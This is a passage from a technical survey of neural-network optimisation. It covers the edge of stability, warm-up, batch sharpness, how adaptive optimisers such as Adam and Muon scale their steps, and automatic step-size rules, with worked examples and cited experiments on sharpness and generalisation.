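With n = 1,000, η = 1.5, and starting values λ = 2 and f = 1, the updates raise the loss from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps. By then λ has fallen to 1.5, and one step later it is below the limit of 1.33. The loss then collapses, and λ ends at about 0.12, less than a tenth of the limit.

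Real networks showed the same three ranges of step size. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the curvature fell when the step size was above 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at the start of training. The accompanying spike in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. The largest usable step size was about 12/λ₀ for networks with rectifier units, three times the model's prediction. All of these experiments used squared error and fairly wide networks. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability is an endless series of small loss spikes like these, each followed by a drop in curvature.

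### Warm-up

Warm-up means starting with a tiny step size and gradually raising it to its full value. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) argue that it works by pushing the weights into flatter regions before the large steps begin. A step size slightly above the stability limit causes a temporary instability that lowers the sharpness, but one far above it makes training diverge. Raising the step size slowly keeps it from going far above the limit.

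Their clearest example is a wide ResNet without batch normalisation, which diverged within three steps when the step size was 0.1 from the start. When they instead raised the step size to 0.1 over the first 1,000 steps, the sharpness fell as the step size grew, and training succeeded. In several other networks, including ImageNet classifiers and translation models, the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warm-up, regardless of how long the warm-up lasted.

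They also started the wide ResNet from weights that the MetaInit method had chosen for their flatness. This network could train at a step size of 0.1 without warm-up, but progressive sharpening soon raised its sharpness to the limit. A flat starting point therefore helps training begin but has little influence on later sharpness.

Warm-up does not always work this way. Some networks started below the limit and still diverged, because their sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps. Others, including the standard ResNet-50, gained nothing from warm-up at the step sizes tested. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) distinguishes two ways sharpness falls during warm-up. In some networks it falls naturally early in training, and warm-up only has to allow time for that. In others, the growing step size causes instability, which reduces the sharpness.

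### Small batches

With small batches, the sharpness of the full training loss does not reliably settle at 2/η. It usually levels off lower, and lower still for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a quantity that does settle there, which they call batch sharpness:

E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one batch, and E is the average over batches. This quantity measures the curvature of the loss along the direction of each step, on the batch used to compute that step.

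Wu and colleagues' example with one weight and two training examples shows why batch sharpness can matter more than average curvature. The average curvature is 2 at both minima, below the limit of 2.86, yet SGD could stay at x = 0 and not at x = 1. At x = 0, the batch sharpness is also 2. At x = 1, the two training examples have curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8. Each one's gradient near that minimum is proportional to its curvature, so the steeper example dominates and the batch sharpness is 3.79, above the limit.

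Andreyev and Beneventano trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a set of house-number photographs. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there for all the step sizes and batch sizes they tried, while full-batch sharpness levelled off below it. SGD with a fixed step size oscillates even on a quadratic loss with low curvature, so oscillation alone doesn't show that training has reached a stability limit. To test for one, they increased the step size or reduced the batch size partway through training. These changes only widened the oscillation if made before batch sharpness reached 2/η, but made the loss jump suddenly if made afterwards, as expected at a stability limit.

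How much flatter small batches make the solution varies between experiments. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports an experiment with 2/η = 200 in which the full-batch sharpness was about 200 with batches of 100 and about 208 with gradient descent. With batches of 100, the batch sharpness reached about 183, slightly below the limit of 200. The 4% difference in full-batch sharpness is tiny compared with the contrasts that Keskar and colleagues found. They used a different measure of sharpness and much larger networks, so the two results do not conflict, but the stability limit alone does not explain contrasts as large as theirs.

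### Transformers and large models

Computing Hessian eigenvalues requires so much computation that most of these records come from networks with about 10 million weights or fewer. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute called critical sharpness, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss to find. It is defined as 2/ηc, where ηc is the smallest step size at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss.

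Kalra and colleagues first trained small GPT-style language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. For AdamW, the relevant limit applies to sharpness rescaled by the optimiser's own step sizes. This rescaled sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the limit while the step size was constant, and rose when the step size was lowered at the end. Critical sharpness followed the same course at a slightly lower level. They then measured critical sharpness in saved copies of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights that had trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and found that progressive sharpening continued throughout training.

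For plain gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with the most weight on the directions in which the gradient is largest. It can therefore rise because the gradient turns towards steep directions, even if no eigenvalue changes. In a small network trained with full batches, critical sharpness stayed almost constant at first and then jumped to the limit, while sharpness itself, the largest eigenvalue, rose steadily. The OLMo-2 result is good evidence that big steps become harder to take as large models train, but weaker evidence about the largest eigenvalue. It does not contradict the widening basins that Zhou and colleagues saw in random slices of language models' loss, because such slices mostly reflect the Hessian's trace.

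The rise in sharpness at the end of the GPT-style runs matters for the original hypothesis because most practitioners lower the step size before training finishes. Lowering it raises the limit on sharpness, and sharpness then increases if training continues for long enough. Large early steps may still have a lasting effect on the solution, but they limit sharpness only while the step size stays large.

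### Test accuracy in the same experiments

Records of sharpness alone cannot show whether flatter solutions do better on new data. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim of a connection between sharpness and generalisation. The central-flow paper does not address the subject because the best generalisation usually also requires small batches, which its theory does not cover.

Studies that measured accuracy had mixed results. Damian and colleagues found that larger steps improved generalisation in one standard full-batch setting. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the best accuracy at step sizes large enough to cause the early jump, when every run had the same number of steps. That comparison favours large steps, because the same number of small steps moves the weights less far, so they repeated it with the number of steps inversely proportional to the step size. The wide ResNet still did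 best with large steps once they had lowered the step size at the end of every run. In a smaller convolutional network, accuracy was the same at all usable step sizes and had no correlation with curvature.

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, used a rule that picks a very large step size at each update, which kept gradient descent at the edge of stability from the start. In some runs the sharpness fell to 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and they proved that it can go no lower with squared error. Those runs stalled at a high training loss. When the researchers kept the step size below K, so that the limit 2/η stayed above 2/K, the same networks moved through slightly sharper regions, fitted their training data and reached better test accuracy. The flattest regions were nearly level places with high loss, often saddle points, so the failures are not evidence against flat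 minima, but they do show that lowering sharpness as fast as possible is a poor goal for training.

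## Optimisers that give each weight its own step size

Gradient descent uses the same step size η for every weight, and its sharpness limit of 2/η depends on the weights sharing that step size. Most large networks instead use Adam or a related optimiser, which gives each weight its own step size and keeps changing it. Adam may remain stable along a direction that is too steep for gradient descent, so a large step size need not lead it to a flat minimum in the same way.

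### How Adam scales its steps

For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

With the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v the last thousand. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Both averages are too small at first because they start at zero, so most versions of Adam divide m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. RMSProp is Adam without averaging the gradients (β₁ = 0), and AdaGrad divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients.

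Suppose the loss is 50x² + ½y² and both weights are at 1. The curvature is 100 for x and 1 for y, and the gradients are also 100 and 1, so gradient descent would move x a hundred times as far as y. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, so it moves both weights by the step size η. Relative to its gradient, x moves a hundredth as far as y.

Adam can adjust its step size only for individual weights. If the loss rises steeply when two weights, x and y, grow together but hardly rises when one grows and the other shrinks, both weights have similar gradients. Adam then scales their steps alike and can't shorten them in the steep direction alone.

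### Do adaptive methods generalise worse?

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared SGD, with and without momentum, against AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam on four tasks. On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, while the best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60%. SGD also had the lowest test loss when predicting the text of *War and Peace* character by character, with RMSProp close behind. The other two tasks were to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. In one, SGD's best score on held-out data was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. In the other, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data.

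The gaps are therefore uneven, and the largest one, on CIFAR-10, partly reflects a worse fit to the training data as well as worse generalisation. The adaptive methods were ahead early but ended with higher training and test error than SGD.

Wilson and colleagues also constructed a problem where adaptive methods fail badly. A linear model has to predict a label of +1 or −1, and slightly more than half of the examples are positive. The first feature of each example equals its label, so the model needs only that feature. The next two features are always 1. Each example also has its own features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Positive examples have one such feature and negative examples have five.

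Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, that fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.97 and the two constant features about 0.013 each, so it classifies every new example correctly. The adaptive methods divide out the size of each gradient, so a feature that helps on all 100 examples gets no more weight than one that appears in a single example. Every weight ends up at +¼ or −¼, which also fits the training data exactly. On a new example only the first three features matter, and the prediction is ¾ for a positive example and ¼ for a negative one. The model therefore classifies every new example as positive and is wrong on nearly half of them.

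The model is linear and the loss is squared error, so the Hessian is the same everywhere and both solutions are equally sharp. Differences in sharpness therefore can't explain this failure, which shows that optimisers can reach equally sharp solutions that generalise very differently.

### The reply from tuning

For each optimiser, Wilson and colleagues tuned the initial step size and its decay, and left the other settings at their defaults. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) attributed the result to this limited tuning in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*. They reproduced the CIFAR-10 gap with the original code and tuning, but when they also tuned momentum and ε, all the optimisers reached nearly the same test error.

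That result is weaker evidence for Adam than it looks. If ε is much larger than √v, the divisor is almost the same for every weight, and Adam becomes SGD with momentum and a step size of η/ε. A thorough enough search over Adam's settings therefore can't do worse than momentum. On ImageNet, the best ε that Choi and colleagues found for NAdam, a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum, was 9,475, about twelve orders of magnitude above the usual value. But in their own training set-up, tuning the step-size schedule was enough to close the CIFAR-10 gap, and this doesn't require Adam to behave like momentum. For a transformer language model, Adam did better than momentum and needed 60% as many steps to reach a target loss.

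Weight decay explains part of the dispute too. Many implementations add a penalty on large weights to the loss, so Adam divides the penalty's gradient, λw, by √v. Weights with large gradients then decay less than the others. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) instead subtracts ηλw from each weight directly. This version, AdamW, generalised much better than Adam and could compete with SGD with momentum on image classification. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default in many current frameworks.

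Adam's reputation for poor generalisation thus comes largely from comparisons that used default settings. In the ResNet-56 results given earlier, Adam's test error was 1.3 to 1.8 points higher than SGD's with small batches, but those results don't show whether fuller tuning would have removed the difference.

### The adaptive edge of stability

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, asked whether Adam has a stability limit like the 2/η of gradient descent. Adam's scaling changes with the gradients, so the simple calculation on a quadratic loss does not apply. They therefore began with "frozen Adam". They trained a network with Adam, saved v partway through, and then retrained the network from scratch with v fixed at the saved values.

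Frozen Adam is gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step size for each weight. Its stability depends on preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of

P^(−½) H P^(−½)

where H is the Hessian and P is the diagonal matrix of the divisors √v + ε. The limit is

(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

or 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. It is 19 times the limit for gradient descent because averaging cancels most of an oscillation. At the limit the gradient along the steepest direction alternates between g and −g, and the running average m is then only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) = 1/19 as large as g.

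As expected, frozen Adam's preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η in full-batch training and stayed there, and its ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising at the same time.

Real Adam settled at the same value of preconditioned sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and varied η, β₁ and β₂ in turn. The formula predicted the plateau each time, even with β₂ = 0.9, when v changes quickly and Adam is least like its frozen version. They found the same result with a small convolutional network and two wide ResNets. Eight adaptive methods, including AdamW, RMSProp and AdaGrad, also settled at the limit for their type of momentum, which is 2/η for RMSProp because it has no momentum.

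The one exception was at extremely small step sizes, where preconditioned sharpness stopped rising before it reached the limit. When the researchers froze v partway through such a run, preconditioned sharpness quickly rose to the limit, so changes in v had been keeping it lower.

With small batches, the limit is only an upper bound on preconditioned sharpness. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, preconditioned sharpness almost reached the limit of 38/η at the largest batch size and stayed lower at smaller ones. In translation models with a long warm-up, it fell along with the limit as the step size grew.

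### How Adam enters sharper regions

Although preconditioned sharpness stopped at its limit, ordinary sharpness kept rising in full-batch Adam. Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 steps of one run with a small step size and found a repeating cycle:

1. Below the limit, ordinary and preconditioned sharpness both rise.
2. Once preconditioned sharpness passes the limit, the weights bounce with growing swings along a steep direction.
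3. The bouncing produces large gradients, which increase v and so shorten Adam's steps.
4. Preconditioned sharpness falls below the limit and the bouncing dies down, but the weights remain in a sharp region and can move on to a sharper one.

Gradient descent has to move to a flatter region to become stable again, whereas Adam can stay where it is and take shorter steps. For example, if RMSProp starts with v = 1 and η = 2.2 on the loss ½x², its first steps multiply x by about −1.2, so x grows in magnitude. The growing gradients raise v, and once √v exceeds 1.1, x starts to shrink. Gradient descent with η = 2.2 would diverge. For a version of RMSProp with one v for all weights, Regis and Chewi give the highest stable sharpness as 2√v/η, which rises with v as the steps get shorter.

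At a larger step size, ordinary and preconditioned sharpness fell together, much as sharpness does in gradient descent. The step size therefore influences whether Adam moves to a flatter region or only adjusts its scaling. In a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, Adam found sharper solutions when η or β₂ was small. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this depends on how fast v adapts relative to how fast the weights move. Because v adapts faster when β₂ is small and the weights move more slowly when η is small, Adam can in both cases adjust its scaling before the weights are pushed out of the sharp region.

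In these experiments, Adam thus still found flatter solutions with larger steps, but there was no fixed ceiling on ordinary sharpness. When full-batch Adam was compared with full-batch momentum, neither always found the sharper solution, since momentum with tiny steps ended sharper than Adam with large ones. Among runs that took about the same number of steps to train, however, Adam's solutions were much sharper.

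### An explanation based on noise

Before these experiments, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, had argued that SGD escapes from sharp basins faster than Adam because of its noise. They model the noise as heavy-tailed, and in their continuous-time model the time to escape is of order

η^(−(α − 1)) / M

where α describes the tails of the noise (2 for a normal distribution, lower for heavier tails) and M measures the set of kicks large enough to leave the basin. With η = 0.001, lowering α from 1.5 to 1.2 reduces the numerator from about 32 to about 4.

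They give two reasons why SGD would escape sooner. Adam averages gradients over time, which smooths out unusually large ones and gives the noise lighter tails. Adam also divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, which evens out the noise across directions and lowers M. In measurements on AlexNet, an image classifier, SGD's noise had heavier tails than Adam's for part of training.

Zhou and colleagues define a sharp minimum as one whose basin is small by a measure related to volume, rather than one with high curvature. They chose this definition because some minima in lopsided valleys generalise well despite being steep in some directions. Their theory also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction inside a basin, which is false for the connected valleys of large networks.

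The full-batch comparison shows that Adam can end up sharper in the ordinary sense without noise. Adam's adjustment of its own scaling is enough to let it settle at high curvature. Noise may still widen the difference, and it may affect basin volume as the theory predicts.

### The sharpness that Adam reduces

Noise can also move Adam towards a different kind of flatness. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, studied how noise makes the weights drift along the floor of a valley of minima after training has reached it. With noisy labels, SGD drifts towards a lower trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries). They proved that Adam instead lowers the sum of the square roots of those entries.

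For the a·b·x network, the two quantities are a² + b² and |a| + |b|. Both are smallest at a = b = 1, so SGD and Adam favour the same solution. They can favour different solutions when the network is the sum of two such products, a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. If the only training example has both inputs and the target equal to 1, the coefficients a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ must add up to 1 to fit it.

| Coefficients | Lowest trace | Lowest sum of square roots |
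| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 |

SGD's measure is the same for both solutions, while Adam's is lower for the one that uses a single input. This preference helps when only a few inputs matter. In experiments with a network of this type, Adam needed less data than SGD to recover the true coefficients. But Adam did no better than SGD at reconstructing a matrix with a simple underlying structure. Li and colleagues think this is because their measure doesn't favour such matrices.

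The result applies under different conditions from two findings that seem to contradict it. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* found that full-batch Adam typically works against flatness, and sharpness rises at the adaptive edge, but both findings concern training with little or no noise, while the loss is still falling. The proof by Li and colleagues concerns noisy training over about 1/η² further steps, with a tiny step size and β₂ so close to 1 that 1 − β₂ is proportional to η². Few practitioners train with a constant step size for that long.

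### Curvature along Adam's steps

Fong and Yang (2026) found in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that preconditioned sharpness can stay well above its limit without harm, especially when β₁ = 0. For example, a weight already at its minimum has zero gradient, so v decays and the divisor √v + ε falls towards ε. The rescaled curvature for that weight becomes enormous, but the weight never moves.

Active curvature, the rescaled curvature along the optimiser's current gradient, has been proposed as a better guide to stability. Like the batch sharpness described earlier, it ignores sharply curved directions that the optimiser isn't moving along. In models up to the size of the language model GPT-2 medium, including fully connected networks, ResNets and transformers, active curvature stayed close to the limit whenever training was at the edge of stability.

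For simple quadratic losses, Fong and Yang proved that changes in v push active curvature back towards the limit from both sides. Above it, growing gradients increase v. Below it, shrinking gradients let v decay, and the steps lengthen again. Gradient descent needs the curvature of the loss to change in order to hover at its edge, but Adam can do so when the curvature is constant. Hovering at the edge is therefore not by itself a sign that Adam is being steered towards flatter regions. (With momentum, the proof has exceptions in which the weights settle even though the active curvature is above the limit.)

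Their theory also predicts that successive gradients at the edge point in nearly opposite directions, and they saw this in all these types of network. Averaging the weights over several steps removed much of the bouncing and often lowered the loss.

### Muon and other ways of measuring a step

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions, and a strength for each pair, called a singular value. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) explains that Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix to about 1, then multiplies the matrix by η. Directions with singular values of 10 and 0.1 then get roughly equal steps, so Muon, unlike Adam, can even out steps in directions that mix many weights. No step can change the layer's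 output by more than about η times the length of its input.

*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines sharpness in a way that covers such methods. Each optimiser implies a way of measuring the size of a step, and its generalised sharpness is the highest curvature dᵀHd over all steps d of size 1 by that measure. Measuring steps by ordinary length gives ordinary sharpness, and rescaling that length by the divisors in P gives preconditioned sharpness. For sign descent, which is Adam without averaging and moves every weight by the same amount, the size of a step is the largest change in any one weight.

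The two minima of the a·b·x network show how much the choice matters. The table's values for Adam are calculated for recent output errors of about 0.1 in size, ignoring ε.

| Measure | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sharpness | 2 | 100.01 | 50 |
| Sharpness for sign descent | 4 | 102.01 | 26 |
| Preconditioned sharpness for Adam | 20 | 101 | 5 |

The second minimum is sharper by every measure, but for Adam the contrast is only a tenth as large. Adam's divisor is about 0.01 for a and 1 for b, so relative to the gradient it takes much shorter steps in b, where the loss is steep.

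Islamov and colleagues ran full-batch experiments with sign descent and with spectral gradient descent, a simpler relative of Muon. Generalised sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, sometimes slightly above. In one case with sign descent, ordinary sharpness stayed far below 2/η, so it could not be used to detect that training was at the edge of stability. There is no efficient way to compute the exact maximum for most of these measures, so the plotted values are estimates that may be too low.

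In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) reached a different result for Muon itself. They wrote its update as a rescaling of the momentum and measured preconditioned sharpness as for Adam. Preconditioned sharpness went well above the expected limit while training remained stable. Ordinary sharpness rose until the network had fitted its data and then dropped quickly, whereas with Adam and RMSProp it levelled off.

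The two studies used different algorithms and different measures, so both can be right. Čović and colleagues suspect that Muon's steps point away from the steepest rescaled directions, but they did not test this. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) show in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that such optimisers may have no single limit. In one of their examples, with a quadratic loss and two weights, every starting point leads to the minimum for step sizes below 4/3. Between 4/3 and 2, about a third of starting directions still do and the rest diverge. With gradient descent, almost every starting point diverges once the step size passes the limit. Their proofs require smooth measures of step size, which rules out the exact measure behind Muon, so the theory does not explain Muon's behaviour, though it makes it less surprising.

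### Sharpness and test error across optimisers

A solution can be sharp in the ordinary sense without being sharp in the geometry set by the optimiser's preconditioner. Full-batch Adam with step size η usually finishes with preconditioned sharpness near 38/η, however high its ordinary sharpness has become. Preconditioned sharpness is also a poor candidate for predicting test error, because it is almost the same for every run at the edge of stability with the same η and β₁.

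In the wide ResNet trained by Cohen and colleagues, smaller values of η and β₂ gave sharper solutions and higher test error. The limit of 38/η doesn't depend on β₂, so ordinary sharpness was the more informative measure in that comparison. Cohen and colleagues state that they are not claiming sharpness caused the higher error.

Čović and colleagues compared optimisers more directly by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 64 runs each for SGD, Adam and Muon. They measured ordinary sharpness and adaptive sharpness, which is designed not to change when the weights are rescaled. With a constant step size, sharper runs of the same optimiser tended to have a larger generalisation gap. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 for ordinary sharpness and from 0.45 to 0.69 for adaptive sharpness. The strongest correlation accounts for less than half of the variation in the gap.

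Neither measure predicted differences in generalisation between optimisers well. With a constant step size, Muon's average adaptive sharpness was 0.82, compared with 1.93 for Adam and 2.06 for SGD, but its generalisation gap was not correspondingly smaller. When the step size decayed during training, as it does in most practical runs, the correlation within each optimiser disappeared and Muon's solutions became the sharpest, at 0.71 compared with 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD. They were also the most accurate, with 94% of validation images correct, compared with 92% for the other two.

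## Rules that choose the step size automatically

Finding a good step size by trial and error takes many training runs, so researchers have long looked for rules that compute one from the loss. Such a rule picks one step size η for all the weights at each update, whereas Adam scales each weight's update separately. When η is fixed, the stability limit caps the sharpness at 2/η, but under an automatic rule the sharpness also affects η, and this feedback can lead training to very different minima.

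### Line searches that require a decrease

A line search tries out a step before taking it. The usual test, which Larry Armijo published in 1966, accepts a step size η if

L(w − η∇L) ≤ L(w) − cη‖∇L‖²

where c is a small constant, often 10⁻⁴. The loss must fall by at least a small fraction of what the slope predicts. If a trial step fails, the search multiplies η by a fixed factor, such as 0.8 or 0.5, and tries again. This is a monotone line search, because the loss falls at every update.

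Along a single direction with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the loss by (1 − ηλ)². A backtracking line search cuts η until the loss falls by at least cη times the squared gradient norm. *On the Interplay Between Stepsize Tuning and Progressive Sharpening* (Roulet, Agarwala and Pedregosa, 2023) shows that this test is equivalent to η ≤ 2(1 − c)/λ, which is slightly below the stability limit of 2/λ when c is small. The search usually stops below this bound because it reduces η in discrete cuts. If λ is 100 and c is small, a search that starts at η = 1 and multiplies it by 0.8 after each failed test stops at about 0.018, where ηλ is about 1.8.

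One test of the line search used a fully connected network, a VGG and a ResNet, with full batches of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and squared error. The line search lowered the loss at every step, but much more slowly than a well-chosen constant step size, and the sharpness rose higher than with any other method. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern on other datasets and architectures, and with RMSProp. In one example, the step size fell about a thousandfold while ηλ stayed just below 2. The gradient grew less than tenfold, so the updates became tiny.

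### Why the sharpness keeps rising

A monotone line search suppresses the bouncing that holds sharpness near 2/η at a constant step size, so nothing pushes the sharpness back down.

Roulet and colleagues show this with the two-variable model that Damian and colleagues used for self-stabilisation. If the rule always sets η = 1.9/λ, each step multiplies the displacement x along the sharpest direction by −0.9, and about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. Nothing then offsets progressive sharpening, which raises λ by ηα per step. If λ and α both start at 100 and α stays fixed, λ reaches about 620 after 1,000 steps and 1,950 after 10,000, while η falls from 0.019 to 0.001.

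Rounding errors can make things worse. In *Flatland*, Galli and colleagues found that the loss before and after a small step was sometimes identical to the last stored digit. The test then failed however small the step was, and the search kept cutting the step size until it reached a safety floor of 10⁻⁶.

### Line searches that allow temporary increases

A nonmonotone line search replaces the current loss on the right-hand side of the test with a reference value R that is at least as large:

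L(w − η∇L) ≤ R − cη‖∇L‖²

Grippo, Lampariello and Lucidi proposed the original version in 1986, with R as the highest of the last few losses. Zhang and Hager later set R to a weighted average of all losses so far, with less weight on older ones. If the losses so far were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and each has half the weight of the next, R is about 0.71, so the next step may raise the loss from 0.6 to almost 0.71. In full-batch training this average never rises, so the loss can't keep rising.

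This small allowance lets larger steps pass. Along a single direction, and ignoring c, the test becomes ηλ ≤ 1 + √(R/L). A monotone search has R = L, which gives the usual limit of 2. In the example the limit is 2.09, which is enough for the bouncing to grow and push training towards flatter regions.

### Rules based on the loss value or the curvature

Boris Polyak's rule from the 1960s needs no trial steps:

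η = (L(w) − L*) / ‖∇L‖²

Here L* is the lowest possible loss, which researchers usually set to zero for networks that can fit their training data. Most versions cap η, because the formula can give very large values when the gradient is small.

Another family measures the curvature along the gradient. Roulet and colleagues propose Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning (CDAT), which for gradient descent is

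η = σ‖∇L‖² / (∇LᵀH∇L)

where H is the Hessian. With σ = 1, the step goes to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation to the loss along the gradient, so this is the greedy choice. With σ = 2, it goes all the way across to the point where the approximation returns to its starting height. If the gradient points along the sharpest direction, that step size is exactly 2/λ.

The loss 50x² + ½y², which has curvatures of 100 and 1, shows how much these rules can differ. Its stability limit is 0.02.

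| Rule | Step size at x = 1, y = 1 | Step size at x = 0.01, y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDAT, σ = 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| CDAT, σ = 2 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Polyak, no cap | 0.005 | 0.25 |

At the second point, most of the remaining loss lies in the flat direction, so CDAT with σ = 2 takes a step twice the stability limit. That step nearly triples the size of x, which turns the gradient towards the steep direction, so the next step size falls to 0.022. The Polyak step is more than twelve times the limit and raises the loss from 0.5 to 3.2. If the steep direction were the only one, Polyak's formula would give 1/(2λ), a quarter of the limit. Roulet and colleagues noted that this one-direction calculation can't explain the large steps they saw in real networks. One likely reason for those steps is the loss left in flat directions.

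In their full-batch experiments, Polyak steps beat both the line search and constant step sizes. The training loss went up and down, ηλ (the step size times the sharpness) oscillated around or above 2, and the sharpness levelled off at low values. The rule mostly chose step sizes near its cap of 1, but it reached them only after the sharpness had fallen far enough, much as in a warm-up.

CDAT with σ = 2 generally matched or beat the best constant step size on training loss, and σ = 2.0625 did better still in all but one case. At σ = 2.5, training usually diverged. The greedy version reduced the loss more in a single step but was always worse than σ = 2 in the long run. A hand-designed schedule with warm-up could still beat CDAT. The rule also depends on measuring curvature along the gradient. When Roulet and colleagues instead set η to 2 divided by the sharpness, training went badly, although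 3 divided by the sharpness could outperform a constant step size.

### Training at the lowest possible sharpness

In *Flatland*, Galli and colleagues used the tolerant approach to seek the largest step size that passes the test. Their line search uses Zhang and Hager's average. If the first trial step fails the test, the search halves η until it passes. If the first trial step passes, the search doubles η until it fails and then goes back one step. In both cases, the final η passes but would fail if doubled. A second version starts from a Polyak step and only halves η.

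The experiments covered six kinds of network, including a fully connected one, ResNet-34 and VGG11, trained on four image datasets with 10 to 100 classes. Each run used full batches of about 5,000 images, and the main experiments used squared error. With both tolerant searches, ηλ was above 2 from the start and for most of training. With a monotone search that used the same doubling and halving, sharpness again kept rising. The tolerant searches also reached lower sharpness than CDAT and SAM, although SAM ran with mostly default settings.

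In most cases the sharpness fell to or near its lower bound, which is 2/K for K classes, or 0.2 for ten classes. The bound comes from the output biases, the constants that the last layer adds to the outputs. The loss averages the squared errors over the K outputs, so its second derivative with respect to any one bias is 2/K, whatever the other weights are. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can't be smaller than any entry on its diagonal, so the sharpness can't go below 2/K.

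Runs that hit the floor early, often within 100 updates, stayed at chance accuracy for many updates, and one stayed there throughout training. Their top K eigenvalues all equalled 2/K. Other eigenvalues were negative, so these runs were at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, and not at minima. The gradients in the hidden layers had shrunk to around 10⁻⁴, and only the biases of the last layer still had a noticeable gradient.

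The paper's formulas explain why such a network gives the same output for every image. Any nonzero average output from the last hidden layer adds to the curvature shared by the last layer's weights and biases, and raises the sharpness above its minimum of 2/K. Rectifier units never output negative numbers, so their average is zero only if every unit outputs zero for every image. The network's final output is then the same for all images. With ten equally common classes, the loss is lowest when that output is 0.1 for each class. This gives a loss of 0.09, which is about the loss of the stalled runs. Units that output zero also pass no gradient back, which keeps the hidden layers from recovering.

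The measurements are consistent with this account. In the stalled runs, more than 95% of the outputs of at least one layer were approximately zero. The share was also very high in runs that succeeded, so silent units alone don't make training fail. When Galli and colleagues removed the biases, two of the three reported networks produced zero for every image and had a sharpness of zero.

### A cap on the step size

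The stability limit explains why keeping η below K rescued these runs. With ten classes and η = 10, the limit is 0.2, which equals the floor. At that step size or above, no region is flat enough for stable training, so self-stabilisation keeps driving the weights towards the flattest regions. With η = 8, the limit is 0.25, so training can be stable in slightly sharper regions where the hidden layers can still respond to the images.

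This argument is only a guide, because sharpness can't fall below the floor, even when the limit does. In a run with 26 classes, η reached 64, which puts the limit at 0.03, but the sharpness stayed at 0.08. Still, the cap kept ResNet-34's sharpness above the floor on the house-number photographs, where the uncapped search had stalled. The capped search often gave better test accuracy than CDAT.

A further experiment shows that the line search itself does not cause training to hit the floor. Galli and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, for which K is 100, with two fixed warm-up schedules. One raised η to 125, then lowered it to 90 for the rest of training, and hit the floor within 50 updates. The other raised η to 90 and kept it there, avoided the floor, and ended with lower training loss and higher test accuracy. Both runs used the same step size for almost all of training, so briefly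 raising η above K was enough to do lasting harm.

These results show that reaching the lowest possible sharpness is not enough for learning, and that rectifier networks with this loss cannot learn at the exact minimum. They are much weaker evidence about the usual hypothesis, because the stalled runs had a high training loss. Galli and colleagues also warn against drawing firm conclusions from 5,000 images. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), a summary from MCML, the Munich research centre where some of them work, states that the findings don't make flatness unimportant.

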